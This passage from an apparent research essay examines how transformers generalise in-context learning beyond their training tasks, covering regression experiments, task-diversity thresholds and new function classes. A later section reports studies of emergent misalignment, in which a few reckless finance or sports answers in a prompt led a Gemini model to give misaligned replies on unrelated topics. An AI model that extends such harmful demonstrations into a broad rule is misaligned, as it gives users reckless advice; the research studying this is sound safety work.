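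Other tests also suggest that a transformer can match least squares on familiar prompts without computing it. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer handled unfamiliar outputs much worse than gradient descent, a standard step-by-step method for solving least squares. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes altering a demonstration to force a chosen wrong prediction. Alterations designed against transformers often affected least squares differently, and their predictions differed more as the chosen prediction became more extreme.

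Test functions can also differ from the training functions in direction rather than size. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions of ten coordinates with weight vectors of length 1. They trained only on weight vectors within a certain angle of one chosen direction, the pole, and tested on vectors in all directions. When the training angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on directions like those in training. Above 120°, they did about equally well in all directions, even almost opposite the pole. With noisy outputs, the change happened at about 135°.

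The transformers generalised to functions outside the training region because they did not match the ideal predictor for the training distribution. That predictor gives zero weight to every function outside the region, so after many demonstrations it settles on the nearest function inside. If the true weights lie 175° from the pole and training stopped at 120°, the nearest candidate is 55° away. The predictor's expected squared error is then 2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85, only slightly below the error of 1 from always answering 0.

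However, in ten dimensions, 94% of all directions lie within 120° of the pole, so the training covered nearly all of the space. This coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the change came at roughly the same angle in three dimensions, where the figure is only 75%. Even so, the result is better evidence that a model can fill a gap in its training than that it can extend a small sample to the whole class.

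Models have more trouble generalising when the training functions leave out a dimension entirely. Even a narrow region around a pole contains weight vectors that use all ten coordinates, but if every training function ignored the third coordinate, nothing in training would teach the model to use it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for linear attention. When all the training functions come from a single subspace, even a long prompt does not remove the error on a function outside it, whereas training on several subspaces can allow generalisation. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, likewise found that transformers failed on weight vectors at right angles to those in training.

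### How many tasks a model needs

The number of training tasks also matters. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on sets of between two and about a million fixed linear functions of eight coordinates, with noisy outputs. An ideal predictor for such a set averages only over the functions in that set.

An example in one dimension shows what goes wrong on a new function. Suppose the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, as in the study. The prompt comes from a line with slope 0.2, and each demonstration happens to be 1 → 0.2. Ridge regression, which allows any slope, gets closer to the truth with more demonstrations:

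| Demonstrations | Predictor limited to the two training slopes | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.195 |

The limited predictor gets worse with more demonstrations because each one favours slope 1 over slope −1 by about 5 to 1. It ends up assigning almost all its probability to slope 1, which is the wrong function. An experimenter who compared only those two hypotheses would see an increasingly strong preference for slope 1.

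With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the limited predictor. With more, they moved towards ridge regression much faster than the limited predictor did. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks eventually made a model more like the limited predictor, while above it more training brought the model closer to ridge regression. Just above the threshold, the transformer did as well as ridge regression on functions halfway between pairs of training functions.

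Poor memory for individual tasks does not fully explain the difference. Raventós and colleagues built a blurred version of the limited predictor, which treats each training function as the centre of a small cloud, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformers still outperformed it.

The threshold rose only moderately with problem size, roughly doubling each time the number of coordinates doubled from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered it. Making a small transformer larger raised it, perhaps because larger networks memorise tasks more easily. A larger model can therefore be less likely to generalise from the same set of tasks.

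### Generalisation that a model later loses

Below the threshold, a transformer can generalise for a while during training and then stop. Panwar and colleagues saw this in a regression experiment, where the models' error on new functions at first matched that of ridge regression, but the models ended up between ridge regression and the limited predictor. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports the same loss of generalisation at moderate task diversity in several settings, including classification. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also describes models that generalise temporarily when the number of tasks is intermediate.

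Surprisingly, such models generalise even though training never rewards them for it. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that generalisation is incomplete memorisation. They studied kernel regression, which fits a function from fixed features of the prompt and learns simple polynomial terms before complicated ones.

An approximate solution for all linear functions needs only terms of degree three, meaning that each term multiplies three numbers from the prompt. If the inputs have a variance of 1, the learner can roughly estimate the weights by multiplying each demonstration's input by its output and averaging the products. It then multiplies this estimate by the query. For the demonstrations 1 → 0.5 and −1 → −0.5, the average product is 0.5, so the prediction for the query 3 is 1.5.

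To tell the training tasks apart, a learner needs higher-degree terms, which depend on how the set of training weights differs from a Gaussian. If it learns the low-degree terms first, it will therefore come close to the general solution before it memorises the training tasks.

If this is right, whether a model generalises depends on how Gaussian its training tasks look, and the number of tasks matters mainly because large random samples look more Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon tested this with transformers trained on 256 tasks. All the task sets had the same mean and covariance, but in two of them the researchers made the weights symmetric and changed the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, reducing it in one set and removing it in the other. At first, every model approached the general solution. The model trained on ordinary random tasks was the earliest to start memorising, the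 one with reduced kurtosis started later, and the one with none kept generalising throughout training. A simpler network with fixed features generalised almost perfectly in three dimensions after training on four well-chosen tasks.

This is good evidence about linear regression, the only problem Turnbull and Simon studied. It also raises a doubt about the threshold, because they expect even the four-task network to memorise if training continues indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above the threshold when they trained small models four times as long, but no finite run can rule it out.

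Performance on familiar tasks does not show whether a model is getting worse at new ones. In Turnbull and Simon's calculations, the error on the training tasks kept falling while the error on new tasks rose. A later checkpoint can score better on the experimenter's test but worse on tasks very unlike it.

### New classes of function

In the hardest case, no function in the classes used for training fits the demonstrations. Panwar and colleagues tested this with functions built from products of two input coordinates. Their inputs had ten coordinates, which give 55 such products, counting squares like x₃². Each class has a fixed set of ten products, and each function in the class is a sum of those products with its own random weights. The researchers trained each transformer on between 10 and 5,000 of these sets, then tested it on sets it had not seen in training.

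With 10 training sets, a transformer did well on functions from those sets and badly on functions from others. As the number of training sets increased, its errors on unseen sets approached those of least squares on all 55 products, and eventually those of the Lasso, which favours sparse weights. Meanwhile, its errors on the training sets rose until they were about the same as on unseen sets.

The 5,000 sets are a tiny sample of the roughly 29 billion possible ones. For a new set, the most similar of 5,000 random sets typically shares only six of its ten products, so a model restricted to its training sets would miss about four terms. These transformers had learned the more general rule that the output depends on a few products that they must identify from the prompt. But the new classes were presumably still combinations of products seen in training, since 5,000 random sets of ten almost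 certainly include all 55.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found much less generalisation when they trained a transformer on only two function classes at a time. When a prompt came from either class, the transformer did almost as well as a model trained on that class alone. For example, after training on functions with either 2 or 20 active coordinates out of 20, it handled both kinds well with 16 demonstrations.

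With about four active coordinates, the transformer's predictions lay between those of the two specialised models. An ideal predictor would put all its weight on the dense class here, because sixteen exact demonstrations from a function with four active coordinates rule out every function with two. The transformer's intermediate predictions therefore differ from what ideal averaging over hypotheses would give, but they were still about as accurate as those of the better specialised model.

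Compromise failed when the classes were less alike. The researchers trained another transformer on straight lines and cosine waves, then gave it demonstrations from weighted sums of the two, such as half a line plus half a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, but when both contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic and fitted neither the demonstrations nor either class.

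The model had similar trouble with waves of unfamiliar frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the roughly one billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones.

Panwar's transformers could handle new combinations and Yadlowsky's couldn't, probably because Panwar's were trained on thousands of ways to combine the same parts, while Yadlowsky's were trained on lines and waves only separately. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

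A model may also treat an unfamiliar function as the nearest familiar one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that a transformer given functions from an unseen class behaves as though it were fitting a function from its training classes to the demonstrations. When training had included several classes, it tended to use whichever gave the lowest error in the new setting. Similarly, when Deora and colleagues tested their model on a higher Markov order than any in its training, it used the most detailed statistics it had learned.

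A model may still be able to do a task outside its training classes one step at a time. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* points out that a Bayesian learner gives such a task zero weight however many demonstrations it sees, but can carry it out if given a plan that splits it into familiar subtasks. The demonstrations must identify each subtask, and the errors from the steps add up.

Yadlowsky and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to language, where it is much less clear what counts as a class of tasks or a blend of two classes. They also tried to train a version of their model that represents numbers as tokens, as language models do, but its loss barely improved.

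### When the breadth of the rule is ambiguous

Demonstrations given to a language model often leave unclear how widely a rule applies. Suppose every demonstration answers a question about money with reckless advice. Both "give reckless advice about money" and "give reckless advice about everything" fit. The two rules predict the same behaviour on any question about money, so telling them apart requires a question about something else, such as loneliness.

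A model shows *emergent misalignment* when a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning, and later found that examples in a prompt can cause it too.

An ideal learner's answer depends on how the questions were chosen. If they were drawn at random from the subjects the rule covers, and the broad rule covers ten equally common subjects, eight examples about money would favour the narrow rule by 10⁸ to 1. The same reasoning led people to infer powers of two from the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. But users choose the questions, and the assistant only answers them. Both rules predict the same eight answers to these questions, so the examples leave the odds unchanged and the learner's answer depends on its prior.

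In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the presentation of the examples matters. They gave a Gemini model eight harmful answers about either finance or extreme sports. The same text appeared either as examples of the assistant's replies or as extracts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions on a range of subjects, and another model judged its replies.

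Presenting the answers as examples raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten samples of harmful answers for each subject. Some of the 64 questions were themselves about money or physical risk, so the researchers also looked at 35 that were not:

| Subject of the harmful answers | Presented as examples | Presented as documents |
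|---|---|---|
| Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

A Grok model showed a smaller gap, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. A preference for the broad rule measured in one model with one kind of prompt therefore does not necessarily hold for other models or prompts.

The Gemini model may have inferred a broad rule about how to behave, or it may simply have imitated the prompt. Several results favour imitation. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked the model to continue in the same style, even the documents produced high rates of misaligned replies, while the same request with safe answers produced none. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict this, because following a pattern does harm only when the pattern is harmful. They also cite earlier work by Afonin and colleagues, who describe a conflict between safety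 and following the context, and found that telling a model to put the context first made the effect stronger.

Even a model that imitates its demonstrations has to determine which pattern to continue. In more than a quarter of its replies to unrelated questions, the model continued something broader than "reckless advice about money", since that pattern would give it no reason to answer a question about loneliness badly. The model's different responses to examples and documents are consistent with both imitation and rule inference. A learner that infers a rule should also respond to examples of an assistant's replies but not to a stranger's document, because only the examples are evidence of how this assistant behaves.

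A better test would add disambiguating examples to the prompt, combining the reckless answers about money with sensible answers on several other subjects. Only the narrow rule, to be reckless about money alone, fits both kinds of example. A model that infers a rule should then behave normally outside finance regardless of the order of the examples, whereas one that continues the tone of the latest text should behave worse there when the reckless answers come last.

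### What to test on the new inputs

A measured preference supports predictions about more inputs of the same kind. If a model agrees with hypothesis *h* on all of 1,200 randomly chosen disambiguating queries, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.25% of queries from the same source. This bound holds for that version of the model and that way of building prompts.

The limit weakens when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose long reviews make up 1% of the test queries and 20% of the queries the model gets later. If the reviews are otherwise similar, the model's disagreement rate could be up to 20 times as high, or 5%. If the test included no long reviews, there is no limit. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* uses the same kind of ratio to bound a model's error on unfamiliar tasks. Training distributions with heavier tails, which include more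 unusual tasks, keep the ratio smaller but make the model less accurate on common tasks.

Experimenters can only test some things on the new inputs themselves, most basically whether the model can apply *h* to them. They can test this by giving demonstrations that only *h* fits, followed by distant queries. If the model fails, its preference between hypotheses hardly matters for predicting its behaviour on those inputs.

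If it succeeds, the next step is to return to the ambiguous demonstrations and move the queries away from them gradually, because performance can start to decline early. Naim's transformers were nearly perfect within the training range but had lost a sixth of the variation by three times that range. The experimenter should record the answers as well as whether they match *h*, because answers that stop growing suggest a cap and answers that repeat a nearby label suggest copying.

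A test that changes only the queries isn't enough if the demonstrations will also change in use, since a model can handle one change and fail on the other. In the study of harmful answers, questions about topics other than money or sport served as the distant queries. A test limited to finance could not have shown whether the model had learned the narrow rule or the broad one.
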